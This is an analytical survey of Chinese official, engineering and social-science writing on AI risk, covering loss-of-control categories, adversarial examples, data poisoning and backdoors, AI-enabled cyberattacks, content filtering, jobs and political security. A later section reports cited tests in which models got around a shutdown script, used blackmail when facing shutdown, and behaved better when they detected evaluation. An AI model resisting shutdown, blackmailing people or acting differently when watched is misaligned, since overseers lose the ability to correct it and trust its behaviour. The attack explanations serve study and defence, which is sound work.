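Many of the weaknesses arise without an attacker. In a section on data, translated by CSET, TC260 points out that companies often hire outside workers to label training data, and that these workers see the original records. A person who withdraws consent cannot easily remove their data from a model that has already learned from it. TC260 also mentions that regulators fined a Swedish high school 200,000 kronor in August 2019 for taking attendance with facial recognition.

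According to its preface, the white paper is primarily about the security of AI itself, so the AI system is the asset to protect. A scheme of threats against assets does not easily cover a very capable system that harms people by pursuing a bad goal, with no attacker and no malfunction. Someone could call the bad goal a vulnerability, but there would be no outside threat, and in the extreme case the system being protected would itself be the threat.

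A passage on algorithms is sometimes cited as an exception because it appears to warn of self-improving AI. In it, TC260 writes that neural network algorithms have "emergence" (涌现性) and "autonomy". It uses "emergence" to mean that simple underlying rules produce complex behaviour that no single step determines, and "autonomy" to mean that deep learning algorithms can "learn and evolve" from huge amounts of unlabelled data without programmers intervening.

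In context, this passage explains why people cannot understand such systems. It is in a section on black boxes, the conclusion is that emergence and autonomy easily produce them, and TC260 says explicitly that it means the autonomy of "today's weak AI". "Evolve" probably refers to ordinary training, in which a program adjusts its internal numbers to fit the data. An intelligence explosion would instead require a system that redesigns itself to become better at redesigning itself, which TC260 does not suggest. The passage is therefore weak evidence of concern about extreme risk.

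TC260 knew that others were concerned about extreme risk, because the same paper summarises the Asilomar Principles. It lists the thirteen of the 23 principles that cover ethics and values, from "security" to the prohibition of an AI arms race, and these include human control. It leaves out the five on longer-term issues, among them existential risk. TC260 may have done this only because the section is about ethics, but the paper's survey of international statements still lacks the most direct one about extreme risk.

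### Loss of control as a category of its own

In January 2021, TC260 issued guidance on preventing ethical risks from AI. It is thought to have been the first text by an official standards body in China to make loss of control a separate category of risk. In 2024, TC260 issued a wider set of principles in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*.

The categories are probably the source of those in *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* ("Research on AI ethical risks and governance"), an April 2025 study by the China Center for Information Industry Development, another institute of the industry ministry. The study divides ethical risk into five kinds: infringement of individual rights, discrimination, harm to society through misuse or technical limits, unclear responsibility, and loss of human control over AI.

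Treating loss of control as a separate category matters in practice. If it is listed only as a possible result of a black box, a company may consider the matter closed once it has made its system easier to explain. A separate category requires the company to say what it has done so that people can intervene. But the category doesn't specify how severe the loss of control is. It covers both a delivery robot that ignores its operator and a system that permanently escapes human authority, and classing both as ethical risks makes readers more likely to think of the robot.

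### From dangers to desirable properties

By 2021, official writing was moving from lists of dangers to lists of properties that AI systems should have. CAICT's AI security framework of December 2020 was a step in this direction because it was meant to guide the protection of AI systems. The best example is the white paper on trustworthy AI that CAICT and JD published in July 2021. In its preface, CAICT names stability, explainability and fairness as the core concerns. CAICT wants AI that is controllable, reliable, transparent and explainable, and that protects privacy, assigns responsibility clearly and respects diversity.

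A list of dangers might include the risk that biased data may lead a loan program to reject qualified immigrants, while a list of properties would include fairness as a requirement. Once people have agreed on a measure of fairness, a tester can compare how often the program approves similar applicants from different groups, then certify it or send it back. Standards bodies and companies find lists of properties convenient because engineers can build to them. CAICT and JD also named some techniques, which CSET's summary presents as ways to help AI systems withstand cyberattacks. These include federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without handing over their data, and differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to prevent anyone from identifying individuals.

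International work on AI principles encouraged the change. The European Commission's experts published seven requirements for trustworthy AI in April 2019, and the G20 countries adopted AI principles in June. That month, China's national committee on AI governance also issued eight principles, including fairness, respect for privacy, and being "secure and controllable". CAICT presented its 2021 paper as a way to turn such abstract principles into technology and products. The science ministry's ethical norms of September 2021 similarly set out six basic requirements.

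Classifying risks by a system's properties leaves out some harms that earlier lists covered, such as unemployment and malicious use. These harms depend on how people use the system and on the economy around it, so they can't be found by inspecting the system.

Loss of control translates better, because controllability is its opposite. However, the word's meaning varies between documents. The "controllable ecology" that CAICT recommended in 2018 meant an industry free of foreign bottlenecks, while the trustworthy AI paper applies "controllable" to the AI system. Controllability is also harder to test than fairness. An engineer can confirm that the off switch works today, but if the system keeps learning, that result is weaker evidence that it will work next year.

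According to CSET's summary, CAICT and JD also recommended caution in AGI research. This was new for CAICT, which in 2018 had mentioned general intelligence only as a goal. The recommendation was not binding, but it shows that by 2021 the institute no longer saw more general AI simply as a cure for the faults of narrow AI.

The shift from dangers to properties was never complete. CESI had already asked for transparency in 2018, and TC260's 2019 paper has a section on the attributes of AI security as well as lists of attacks and weaknesses. CAICT's 2022 white paper on AI-generated content emphasized dangers again. In a commentary with Creemers, Arcesati describes it as a techno-optimist tour of uses in media, shopping, manufacturing and health care, followed by a discussion of the challenges. The first challenges it discusses are online information and network security, partly because companies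 still had trouble moderating what their systems produced. The white paper refers to guidelines on algorithms that the internet regulator had issued in 2021. CAICT was applying the old category of "information security", meaning control of content, to a new technology.

### The lists compared

The table sets out the main documents up to 2022. The last column records whether loss of control appears and in what role.

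| Document | Body | Categories | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standardization white paper, January 2018 | CESI | Safety; ethics; privacy | Not a category; CESI warns of decisions without a controller |
| AI data security white paper, August 2019 | CAICT | Data problems AI faces; data problems it causes; disputes it makes worse | Not a category |
| Security and rule of law guidelines, August 2019 | WAIC | Algorithms; data; intellectual property; jobs and income; legal liability | Yes, as a result of black boxes or attacks on data |
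| AI security standardization white paper, October 2019 | TC260 (CSET translation) | Attacks; weaknesses in algorithms, data, infrastructure and applications; abuse | Not a category; "autonomy" appears as a cause of black boxes |
| Guidance on ethical risks, January 2021 | TC260 | Probably infringement; discrimination; social harm; responsibility; loss of control | Probably yes, as a category |
| Trustworthy AI white paper, July 2021 | CAICT and JD | Properties, above all stability, explainability and fairness | Through its opposite, controllability |
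| AI-generated content white paper, 2022 | CAICT | Chiefly online information and network security | Not among the chief concerns |

The five sources put biased decisions under different headings. CESI put them under ethics, CAICT under data, and both the Shanghai conference and TC260 under algorithms, while the trustworthy AI paper treated them as a failure of fairness. All five meant much the same thing, for instance a program that treats women or immigrants worse because of the examples it learned from. A count of "algorithm risks" across these documents would therefore mostly reflect how each one sorted its risks.

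The sources differed more on loss of control. CESI worried about unforeseen decisions, and the conference worried about systems that their developers could not explain. CAICT and JD treated controllability as a quality that testers should look for. None of them described how a machine might come to resist correction or estimated how likely that was.

### How CAICT treats loss of control now

CAICT did describe such behaviour in its AI security governance report, published in January 2026. The report, a guide for industry, sorts the challenges into four groups: those inside the models, in their use, in management within companies, and in coordination between companies. ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, says the report's four authors have ties to CAICT, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and an industry alliance.

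The first group includes test results from American models. CAICT cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 got around a shutdown script in 7 of 100 tests, although its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. It also cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 faced shutdown and used blackmail in 84 percent of cases, and research suggesting that some models behave better when they detect that they are being evaluated. These results come from artificial situations, so they do not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. They are much more specific than anything in the white papers of 2018 to 2022.

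CAICT links these cases to "emergence", a term TC260 had used in 2019 to explain why people could not understand an algorithm. CAICT uses it for abilities that appear in very large models but not in smaller ones, and says that developers can neither predict these abilities from theory nor precisely limit them through training. It says the systemic problems that could follow include failures of value alignment and even "technological loss of control" (技术失控). Its suggested tests include misleading a model about whether it is in training or in use, and hiding a trap inside a routine task to see whether the model conceals what it can do.

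Most of the report covers more familiar risks. CAICT found that every language model it tested gave false answers at least 10 percent of the time, and that the rate was above 30 percent for models that also handle images or sound. The report also discusses emotional dependence on chatbots, hiring software that rejects older applicants, and how hard it is for a small safety team to influence a large company. ChinAI notes that CAICT's own safety benchmark covered "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity" in April 2024, but that a May 2025 update covered only false answers. CAICT still planned to address such risks, since "frontier" is one of the five dimensions in the benchmark's second version.

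CAICT gives self-awareness and loss of control in AGI a "medium-low" priority in a 58-page report on AI safety released on 24 November 2025. The ranking does not appear in its January report. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI, CAICT judges each risk by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. It rates the harm from these AGI risks as very severe, but their near-term likelihood and the maturity of the technology as low. CAICT adds that they call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

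Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries rank above loss of control of AGI, at medium priority, because they are likely and the technology is mature, although the harm is relatively small. This order is a defensible guide to what a company should fix this year, but it has two weaknesses as a judgement of how much a risk matters. First, the main reason to think that loss of control of AGI is unlikely soon is that AGI does not exist yet, so likelihood and maturity largely measure the same thing, and the method marks the risk down twice. Second, the method gives little weight to lead time. If preparations would take ten years, starting them only once the danger is likely would be too late.

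The method also depends on estimates of likelihood, but CAICT wrote in January that the chances of some serious events, such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons, are difficult to calculate. The November report's evidence on self-awareness is thin. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT cites a case of AI agents conversing in a non-human language, but machines have long exchanged data in codes that people cannot read, and this requires no awareness.

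CAICT put most of its practical effort into testing models. With the November report, it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts.

The January report has a similar order of concerns. CAICT expects near- and medium-term work to focus on watermarks for generated content, explainable systems, better management and tests for particular industries. It places machines that surpass human intelligence, and perhaps become conscious, in the "distant future". CAICT writes that it is very uncertain whether their behaviour would remain consistent with humanity's core interests, and recommends research on safety by design and more international cooperation.

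## What did engineers write about cyberattacks and attacks on AI systems?

Security engineers wrote much of the Chinese literature on AI risk, and they usually sorted attacks by whether AI was the attacker's tool, the defender's tool or the target. For example, a criminal can use AI to write a convincing fraudulent email, a bank can use AI to filter out such emails, and a criminal who studies the filter can reword the email until it gets through. CAICT's six categories of 2018 could include all three situations but did not separate them.

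### Fang Binxing's three kinds of AI security

Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, is one of China's most senior specialists in network security. Journalists often call him the father of the Great Firewall, the system that blocks many foreign websites. In 2020 he published a book, *人工智能安全*, and an essay, *人工智能安全之我见* ("My view of AI *anquan*"). When Fang and three co-authors cited the book in 2021, they translated the *anquan* in its title as "safety and security".

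Fang gives the clearest English version of his scheme in a 2025 book, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety*, which covers "AI for security, AI security and AI safety". "AI for security" is the use of AI to protect networks. "AI security" concerns weaknesses in the AI system itself. In the chapter *AI Security*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), including Fang, look for these weaknesses in the data, the software framework, the algorithm, the model and the way people operate the system. "AI safety" concerns the harm that AI does to the people and things around it. Chinese engineers also call the weaknesses "endogenous" and the resulting harms "derivative", and both terms were in use by 2021.

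A self-driving car illustrates all three. Software that watches the car's internal network for intruders is AI for security. If a sticker on a road sign can mislead the car's camera, that is an AI security problem, and if the car hits someone, that is an AI safety problem. This use of the English words "security" and "safety" matches the rule of thumb that Zhao Xingyu borrowed from Bloomfield and Rushby.

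A criminal's use of AI is harder to classify, because "AI for security" suggests only defence. *AI-Enabled Network Attack Analysis and Classification* (Wang Zhi, 2022), a review from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, puts both attack and defence under "AI + security" and reserves "AI security" for the problems of AI itself. By this definition, AI-written fraud is not, strictly speaking, an AI security problem.

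Fang doubted that any general defence existed. In a public conversation with a Tencent vice-president in September 2020, which the news site Huanqiu reported, he argued that each new technology brings security problems, and that engineers must first find the natural weak points of the "host technology". He also wanted laws, institutions and emergency plans, because he thought security was not only a technical problem. He also warned about AI that defends its own survival, but most of the engineers' work in these years assumed a human attacker.

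### How a small change fools a classifier

The best-studied weakness of AI is that a tiny change to an input can produce a wrong answer. Suppose a program distinguishes stop signs from speed limit signs in greyscale pictures of 10,000 pixels. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The program multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A total above zero means "stop" and one below zero means "speed limit". A certain picture of a stop sign scores +0.6, so the program classifies it correctly.

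An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01, a change of one percent of the brightness range that hardly anyone would notice. Each altered pixel lowers the score by only 0.0001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 1, to −0.4, and the program reports a speed limit. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01, which is why ordinary camera noise does much less harm than a deliberate pattern.

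Engineers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Neural networks are much more complicated than this program, but they can fail in a similar way. The *AI Security White Paper* from the telecommunications company Huawei explains the problem well. It is usually dated to 2018, although the bibliography that lists Fang's essay gives September 2019. According to the paper, an attacker doesn't need to know a model's weights. The attacker can query the model many times, train a substitute on its answers and design adversarial examples against the substitute, which often fool the original too. Keeping a model secret therefore gives only limited protection. Attacks that alter real objects are harder, because an altered road sign has to fool the camera from different distances and angles.

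Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. Many companies retrain their intrusion detectors on traffic from their own networks. An attacker can feed in carefully chosen traffic over time until the detector learns to treat it as normal, and then attack. Huawei cites an experiment on medical data in which researchers made 8 percent of the training data malicious. The model's suggested dose changed by 75 percent for half of the patients in the data, though no real patient received those doses.

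Huawei describes two more kinds of attack. Someone who builds or handles a model can put a backdoor in it, so that it works normally until an input contains a particular pattern, such as a mark in the corner of an image. Inspectors have trouble finding the backdoor because a neural network consists of numbers and has no source code to read. An attacker can also copy a model by querying it repeatedly, which TC260 listed too. This steals the owner's investment and helps the attacker design adversarial examples.

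Developers can defend a model by adding adversarial examples to the training data, screening suspicious inputs or blurring them slightly, but Huawei wrote that these defences work only in specific scenarios and cannot stop all adversarial examples. Software can sometimes prove that no small change to an input will fool a model, but the proof takes too long for large models. Huawei therefore also recommended ordinary engineering precautions: isolating the model from other functions, running several models side by side, and having a safe state to fall back on.

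This advice suits a company that sells AI products. Huawei wanted to protect the integrity and confidentiality of models and data. By that standard, a model is secure if nobody has tampered with it or copied it, regardless of what its owner uses it for.

### The Academy of Engineering's project

The Chinese Academy of Engineering looked at the same problems from the state's point of view. In March 2019 it launched the consulting project that later funded the paper by Liu, Gao and others on AGI. The project's title pairs AI *anquan* with "autonomous and controllable" development (自主可控), which here refers to independence from foreign suppliers, not to autonomous machines.

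The project's results filled much of the June 2021 issue of the academy's journal, *Strategic Study of CAE*. The AGI paper was unusual because most contributions dealt with existing technology and ended with advice on what the government should build.

Fang, Shi and colleagues (2021) believed that attackers' use of AI would worsen existing threats and create new ones. Their paper, *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Attacks*, traced the effects on political, economic, social and defence security and described three new forms of attack. AI could run large denial-of-service attacks without human direction, flooding a website with traffic until it fails. It could also imitate people well enough to trick others into giving up passwords, and aim malicious software at one chosen victim.

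The engineers expected future attacks that adapt to their surroundings to stay hidden, attacks by many programs that coordinate with one another, and attacks that "evolve" on their own. "Evolve" here probably refers to malicious software that keeps changing to get past defences, which is a much more modest idea than an intelligence explosion.

Fang and colleagues wanted China to upgrade its systems for both attack and defence to build "equivalent capabilities" (对等能力), which presumably means the ability to match rival states. They also asked organisations to share security data, and wanted tests in which AI attackers and defenders face each other, so that the technology would soon be usable. A rival state could take the same advice as a reason to build more attack tools of its own. The abstract does not mention any agreement to limit such tools.

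Fang also worked on the paper about defence, *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Cyberspace Security Defense*. In it, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2021) argued that AI suits the work because defenders have to make sense of huge amounts of data from many sources as it arrives. They proposed a "knowledge brain", a growing store of knowledge about attacks, to help software recognise new ones. They also wanted the defensive AI itself to be evaluated, because it might have security holes.

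### Protecting content and groups of drones

*Development of Content Security Based on Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu and Wang, 2021) applied these ideas to censorship and fraud. Zhu and Wang worried that forged faces and voices would allow large-scale, hidden political manipulation, and that criminals were using recommendation software to send false stories to the people most likely to believe them. They also listed poisoning, backdoors, adversarial examples and model theft as threats to the software that reviews content.

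The last point gives adversarial examples an unusual political meaning. Someone who alters a forbidden picture so that the filter misses it has attacked an AI system, whether the picture is pornography or a photograph of a protest. A filter that resists such changes blocks both more reliably. The engineering problem is the same in both cases, and Zhu and Wang discuss it without asking which content the state should block.

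Most of their evidence is what companies reported about their own products. Baidu counted more than 51.54 billion harmful items in 2020, while CAICT gave a figure of 14.54 billion for the first half of 2018. The increase might reflect more harmful material, more thorough searching or a wider definition. Political sensitivity was one of Baidu's six review categories. Zhu and Wang also say that censorship is growing even in Norway, Japan and Italy, and cite a University of Michigan project that collected over 21 billion measurements worldwide. But that figure is the number of tests the researchers ran, so it doesn't show how many pages were blocked.

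Zhu and Wang proposed a three-step plan, with first results by 2025, world-class research by 2035 and world leadership by 2050. The government would build a large, open and shared "cyber range", a simulated network on which users could practise attacks on content and defences against them. It would also use real data to build a large simulator of society for "public opinion attack and defense", in which officials could intervene and watch the effect. They conceded that AI could not yet reliably spot illegal acts in live video on its own, so they wanted people and software to work together.

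In *Artificial Intelligence Security in Multiple-Unmanned System Cooperation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) wrote about groups of drones and other unmanned machines for military and civilian use. They thought security research on such groups was in its infancy, and divided the challenges into endogenous and derivative ones. The studies they cite cover insecure radio links between drones, hostile members inside a group, and the danger that drone swarms could escalate a war.

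Machines that cooperate can have a weakness that a single machine doesn't. Suppose five drones agree on an altitude by averaging their reports. Four report 100 metres, but an attacker has taken over the fifth and makes it report 200. The group settles on 120 metres, although the other four drones are working correctly. The averaging rule is the endogenous weakness, and a collision at the wrong altitude would be the derivative harm. A rule that ignores extreme reports would help here, but might fail if the attacker controlled three drones.

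Shi and colleagues recommended more specialists, better services for the industry and a national platform for verifying unmanned systems. Such a platform could find the fault in the averaging rule before anyone flew the drones. It would be less useful against the risk of escalation, which depends on how commanders use drones that work.

### Why foreign chips and software counted as a risk

A foreign supplier can endanger an AI system by delivering a flawed product or by refusing to deliver. Huawei included the first danger among its five challenges, listing security holes and backdoors in chips and software platforms. Wang Zhi reproduces a similar list from a team at Tencent, which includes hardware backdoors, attacks through software that a system depends on, and supply chain attacks. A Chinese developer who starts from a foreign model would find it especially hard to rule out a backdoor,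 for the reason Huawei gave.

In September 2020 the Chinese security company 360 announced 24 security flaws of this sort in TensorFlow, a Google software framework that developers around the world use. Most software has some security flaws, and they are not evidence of sabotage.

The second danger, that a chip without flaws may still be impossible to buy, became real in May 2019, two months after the academy started its project, when the American government restricted the sale of American technology to Huawei. *Anquan* covers this danger, just as "energy security" in English covers the supply of oil, though most English-speaking security engineers would call it a trade problem. CAICT had made the same complaint in 2018, when it wrote of a "stranglehold".

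Replacing a foreign chip with a Chinese one protects the buyer from an American export ban, but not necessarily from flaws. Chinese engineers make mistakes too, and a new product with few users has had less testing. The case for replacement is also weaker for software such as TensorFlow, because its code is public. Chinese developers can inspect it, as 360 did, and keep a copy if relations get worse. A factory for advanced chips is harder to copy. Zhu and Wang nevertheless counted SenseParrots, a deep learning platform that the Chinese company SenseTime developed itself, as support for China's content security.

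The concern later appeared in official guidance. TC260's 2024 framework lists risks from computing infrastructure and supply chains alongside bias and adversarial attacks, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners.

### How much had already happened?

Very little of the evidence for AI-assisted attacks came from real attacks. Fang and colleagues cite twelve works. Five are demonstrations, mostly from hacker conferences, of tools for phishing or hiding malicious software. Three are forecasts, by an international group of researchers, the World Economic Forum and the security company Fortinet. Three are books and papers by Fang and his colleagues. Only the remaining one, a March 2018 news article on Facebook's largest data leak, is about an actual incident, and that leak did not require AI.

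Wang Zhi looked for cases more systematically and described 17, from 2016 to 2021. All were studies in which researchers built and tested a tool or method, and he co-wrote at least one of them. In a 2017 experiment, researchers generated emails in the style of Hillary Clinton and Sarah Palin, and most participants thought the emails were genuine. In a 2020 experiment, a program got all of the malicious files past a detector by adding data equal to 2.5 percent of their length.

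Researchers presented DeepLocker at the Black Hat conference in 2018. They encrypted a piece of malicious software and trained a neural network to produce the decryption key only when it recognised the intended victim, for instance from a face. An analyst who obtains a copy therefore cannot work out what the software does or whom it targets.

Wang concluded that attackers could not yet use such methods in practice, above all because they need too much computing power, data and supporting software. This is convincing for DeepLocker, which has to run its network unnoticed on the victim's machine, but less so for fraudulent emails, which an attacker can write on any suitable computer. By Wang's own classification, most of his cases run on the attacker's side.

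The evidence for attacks on AI systems also came from laboratories, but it is more conclusive here because an experiment can show directly that a classifier can be fooled. It cannot show how often criminals would try. Huawei insisted that the risks existed in deployed products as well as in theory, but its examples describe what attackers can do, and the results it cites come from published research. The predictions about self-evolving and self-coordinating attacks had the least support, since nobody had seen either.

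Part of the forecast has since come true, although more slowly than the security companies expected. According to a 2026 guide from Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, Microsoft had still seen no particularly novel AI-driven attacks at the beginning of 2024. Hackers working for states were using language models at the time for translation, programming help and research. Later, Anthropic uncovered an automated hacking operation, and a commentary in Just Security concluded that adversaries everywhere could now hack at high speed and in high volume. The technology was different from what the Chinese engineers had studied. Wang's cases mostly involve small models trained for one task, while the newer attacks use general models that can write code and plan.

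Chinese researchers now treat AI-assisted attacks as a present problem. In *Artificial intelligence for cybersecurity*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe attacks that are increasingly well hidden and change quickly. In April 2026, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in London and signed a joint statement. It warned that groups with limited technical skill and no state backing could acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

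## What did social scientists write about jobs, ethics and the security of the state?

While engineers mostly studied attacks, economists, lawyers and political scientists wrote about harms that can occur without an attacker, such as unemployment, unfair decisions and the spread of unwelcome ideas. CAICT's 2018 white paper had classified most of these under societal and national security.

### A study of jobs, paid for by an investor

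In August 2018 the China Development Research Foundation, a think tank set up by the State Council's research centre, published a long study of AI and employment. Its main authors, Yu Jiantuo and Li Qiwen (2018), drew on factory visits, background papers from companies and universities, and other people's forecasts, but made no national estimate of their own.

The study treats a job as a bundle of tasks. Machines take over routine tasks first, such as sorting parcels or checking standard forms. A job disappears if AI can do the tasks that give it its value, and otherwise it changes. Cost also matters, because factories generally bought a machine only if it would pay for itself within two years. A robot arm that cost 130,000 yuan and replaced two workers paid for itself within one year. Clothing and shoe makers, however, saw little point in automating whole production lines, because the work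 was intricate and the returns were low.

The estimates of jobs at risk come from the researcher Chen Yongwei, the consultancies McKinsey and BCG, and the research institute of the online retailer Alibaba.

| Source | Jobs covered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Yongwei | All of China | About 70 percent exposed to AI, or 60 percent without farming |
| McKinsey | All of China, 2016 to 2030 | 40 to 45 million full-time employees replaced |
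| BCG | Finance, by 2027 | 23 percent of jobs cut or transformed |
| Alibaba's institute | Three kinds of job with merchants on Alibaba's platforms | 96,000 of about 1.8 million jobs replaceable |

The first two figures differ because they measure different things. Chen applied a method from Oxford University to more than 400 Chinese occupations to see which ones machines could technically take over. McKinsey estimated how many people employers would actually replace, and its figure is only 5 to 6 percent of the 776 million people employed in China in 2017. If automation went faster, McKinsey expected almost 100 million people to need a new occupation.

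Chen's 70 percent is probably a share of workers, though Yu and Li describe it as a share of occupations. Farming employed 27 percent of Chinese workers in 2017. If AI threatened nearly all of them and 70 percent of workers overall, it would threaten (70 − 27) / (100 − 27), or about 59 percent, of other workers. That is very close to the 60 percent Chen gives excluding farming.

BCG counted a job as cut or transformed if AI could take over more than two thirds of its working time, including the core duties. It compared the result with its forecast of 9.93 million finance jobs in 2027, which extended the growth of 2003 to 2014. Taking away 23 percent leaves about 7.6 million jobs, so even BCG's figures implied slightly more finance jobs in 2027 than the 7.33 million in 2017.

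Alibaba's institute studied merchants who used AI tools on Alibaba's shopping sites and found that pay had risen by 5.6 to 9.7 percent in the affected jobs. The institute had an interest in reporting good results, and its survey of successful online sellers left out any jobs lost in shops that those sellers put out of business.

The foundation's own evidence comes from visits to Suzhou, Dongguan and Hangzhou between November 2017 and January 2018. Yu and Li counted ordinary industrial automation as AI in a broad sense, so much of this evidence is about robot arms and automated warehouses. In Suzhou, 70 percent of the firms surveyed had fewer staff after automating and 20 percent had more. In Hangzhou, 37 firms had cut 800 production jobs, but 539 of the affected workers moved to other posts in the same firm.

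The figures for Dongguan are harder to interpret. The city's subsidy programme of 2014 to 2016 covered more than 2,400 projects, which cut 250,000 production jobs, about 5 percent of the registered workforce. Elsewhere, Yu and Li write that automation had released only a little over 80,000 workers, and that they soon found other work because the city was short of 150,000 to 200,000 people. The two figures may cover different periods, or the lower one may leave out people who stayed with their employer, but Yu and Li do not explain the difference. The shortage was also of skilled workers, and people who had lost assembly-line jobs would need training to fill those posts.

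City figures can also miss people who leave. At the appliance maker Deyi, the number of production workers fell from 600 or 700 to 195 as the company reorganised and opened an automated factory. Most of those who left went back to their home regions. Yu and Li warn that migrants who lose their jobs may strain public funds in these poorer regions, because China's social insurance is largely local.

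They were still optimistic, and thought China had a ten-year window in which it could automate without mass unemployment, because the working-age share of the population was falling and a growing service sector could employ people who left the factories. But some of the new service jobs already looked insecure. The study's examples include couriers, food delivery riders and data labellers, who mark up examples for AI systems to learn from. China had about 100,000 full-time data labellers and nearly a million part-time ones. In a later chapter, Yu and Li say that AI is very likely to replace many people in these three occupations.

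Yu and Li's advice on training began with children below school age. In poor areas of Gansu, Guizhou and Xinjiang, 19 to 56 percent of children under three had suspect or abnormal results on screening tests, compared with no more than 10 percent in Shanghai. They therefore wanted public money to go first to early education in poor villages. They also wanted vocational schools to teach more general skills and universities to avoid narrow job training. This was safer than CAICT's proposal, a month later, to close courses for jobs that machines would take over.

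Yu and Li recommended lifelong training for adults, which employers would help design and pay for, with better certification of skills. They found that existing courses were often out of date and that the training market had few standards. They also proposed trialling a basic income in some poor rural areas and declining industrial cities. They favoured taxing the wealth that robots produce, and pointed out that a "robot tax" is a tax on the income of the robots' owners.

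The study's only funder was Sequoia Capital China, a venture capital firm that had invested in AI companies. Sequoia's head, Neil Shen, advised the project and wrote a preface, one of the firm's managing directors helped coordinate it, and the researchers visited companies in the firm's portfolio. The study's main message, that China should "actively embrace" AI, suited Sequoia well, but some of its recommendations did not, such as stricter control of mergers and fewer subsidies for AI applications.

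### Discrimination, privacy and liability

Chinese work on discrimination by algorithms often used foreign cases. In 2018 Zhu Tizheng used the American case of Eric Loomis to discuss the risks of AI in criminal judgments. A Wisconsin court had sentenced Loomis partly on the basis of a commercial risk score, and he could not check how the score was calculated because the company kept its method secret. In 2020 Wang Huaijun and Ru Xuhua published an article on algorithmic discrimination and its governance. Weng Chunlu (2025) of the Central Party School cites both works in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (on designing a safety "bottom line" for AI). He observes that foreign scholars paid wide attention to discrimination and violations of rights, while Chinese scholars more often approached the ethics of AI through basic philosophical theory.

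One of his examples is Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In 2018 Zhao wrote of "near worries" and "far worries" about AI. The near worry was that people would grow apart if machines provided everything they needed, and the far worry was superintelligence.

Yang Zhengjun of CAICT took a more practical approach to privacy in the April 2019 article *"智能+"更应重视安全挑战* ("'Intelligence+' should pay more attention to security challenges"). Yang explained that AI systems collect personal information directly and also infer it from seemingly unrelated data, so people have trouble finding out what companies know about them, let alone controlling it. Yang wanted a single law to replace scattered provisions, and China passed its Personal Information Protection Law in August 2021.

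The same article discusses who should pay when a driverless car crashes or a surgical robot injures a patient. Tian Haiping, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, argued that often no single party is responsible, because developers, manufacturers, operators and telecommunications companies all contribute to an AI system. He wanted the law to designate an agent (代理人) through whom to settle rights and responsibilities.

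Suppose a delivery drone loses its network connection and falls on someone. If the law made the delivery company the agent, the injured person could claim from it at once, and the company could then try to recover the money from the network provider. Under the Shanghai conference's guidelines of August 2019, which divide liability according to fault, someone would first have to find out who was at fault for the accident. Tian did not say who the agent should be. The choice matters because whoever pays has the strongest reason to prevent accidents.

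Guo Rui, a law professor at Renmin University, thought that ethical principles should apply to AI systems as well as to people and organisations, because AI's decisions had ethical consequences even though it could not yet make ethical decisions. In practice, he too wanted the law to define the rights and duties of developers, producers and users. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, added that legislation should leave the industry room to grow.

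Weng's 2025 proposals are much stricter. He wants developers to bear lifelong responsibility for extreme harm their systems cause, and independent experts to audit algorithms. He would also make companies that replace workers with robots pay to retrain those workers.

### AI in the doctrine of comprehensive national security

Xi Jinping introduced the doctrine of "comprehensive national security" (总体国家安全观) in April 2014. It originally covered eleven fields, from political and military security to culture, ecology and technology, and the Party has since added more. Political security ranks above the others as the "fundamental" field, and the National Security Law of 2015 repeats this.

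Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan's 2022 paper on how AI affects political security, *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理*, uses a standard definition of the term by the security scholar Liu Yuejin. A country is politically secure if other countries do not interfere with its sovereignty, territory, government, political system or ideology, and if its society is stable and its government firmly established. Under this definition, anything that makes citizens doubt the political system is a security problem, even if no foreigner is involved.

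Zhang and Xu's main example is the recommendation software in news and video apps. It records what people look at, builds a profile of each user and sends more of the same. Sensational and entertaining items crowd out serious politics, users with similar tastes become more extreme together, and official ideology reaches fewer of them. Zhang and Xu call the result an "information cocoon", a term from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who worried that such cocoons would harm democratic debate. Zhang and Xu worry instead that they weaken the "mainstream ideology".

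Zhang and Xu also discuss AI that advises officials. A model can fit its training data so closely that it does badly on new cases, which engineers call overfitting. They argue that a government's policies may fail if it relies on such a model, and they expect rumours and disorder to follow. Their account of overfitting is correct, but they give no example of this happening to a government.

Their evidence on forged videos is weak too. They report that during the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, Reuters found 30 "deepfake" videos that inflamed nationalists on both sides. But by their own account, most of the videos showed protests from 2017 that someone had passed off as new, which is a serious deception but doesn't require AI.

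Zhang Aijun and Wang Fang wrote in 2021 about the political security risks of apps that charge loyal customers more. They also saw signs that automated accounts were manipulating discussions of China on foreign social media, and Zhang and Xu quote their passage on this as evidence of a threat to China's ideology.

In *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系* ("AI and international relations in the next ten years"), Huang Zhong (2019) did not expect AI to fundamentally change the balance of military power for the time being. But he expected it to lead to a new arms race, increase the risks of terrorism and nuclear proliferation, and make Western governments more willing to attack small and medium-sized countries. He also thought AI could intensify the contradictions of capitalism and help cause a more destructive economic crisis.

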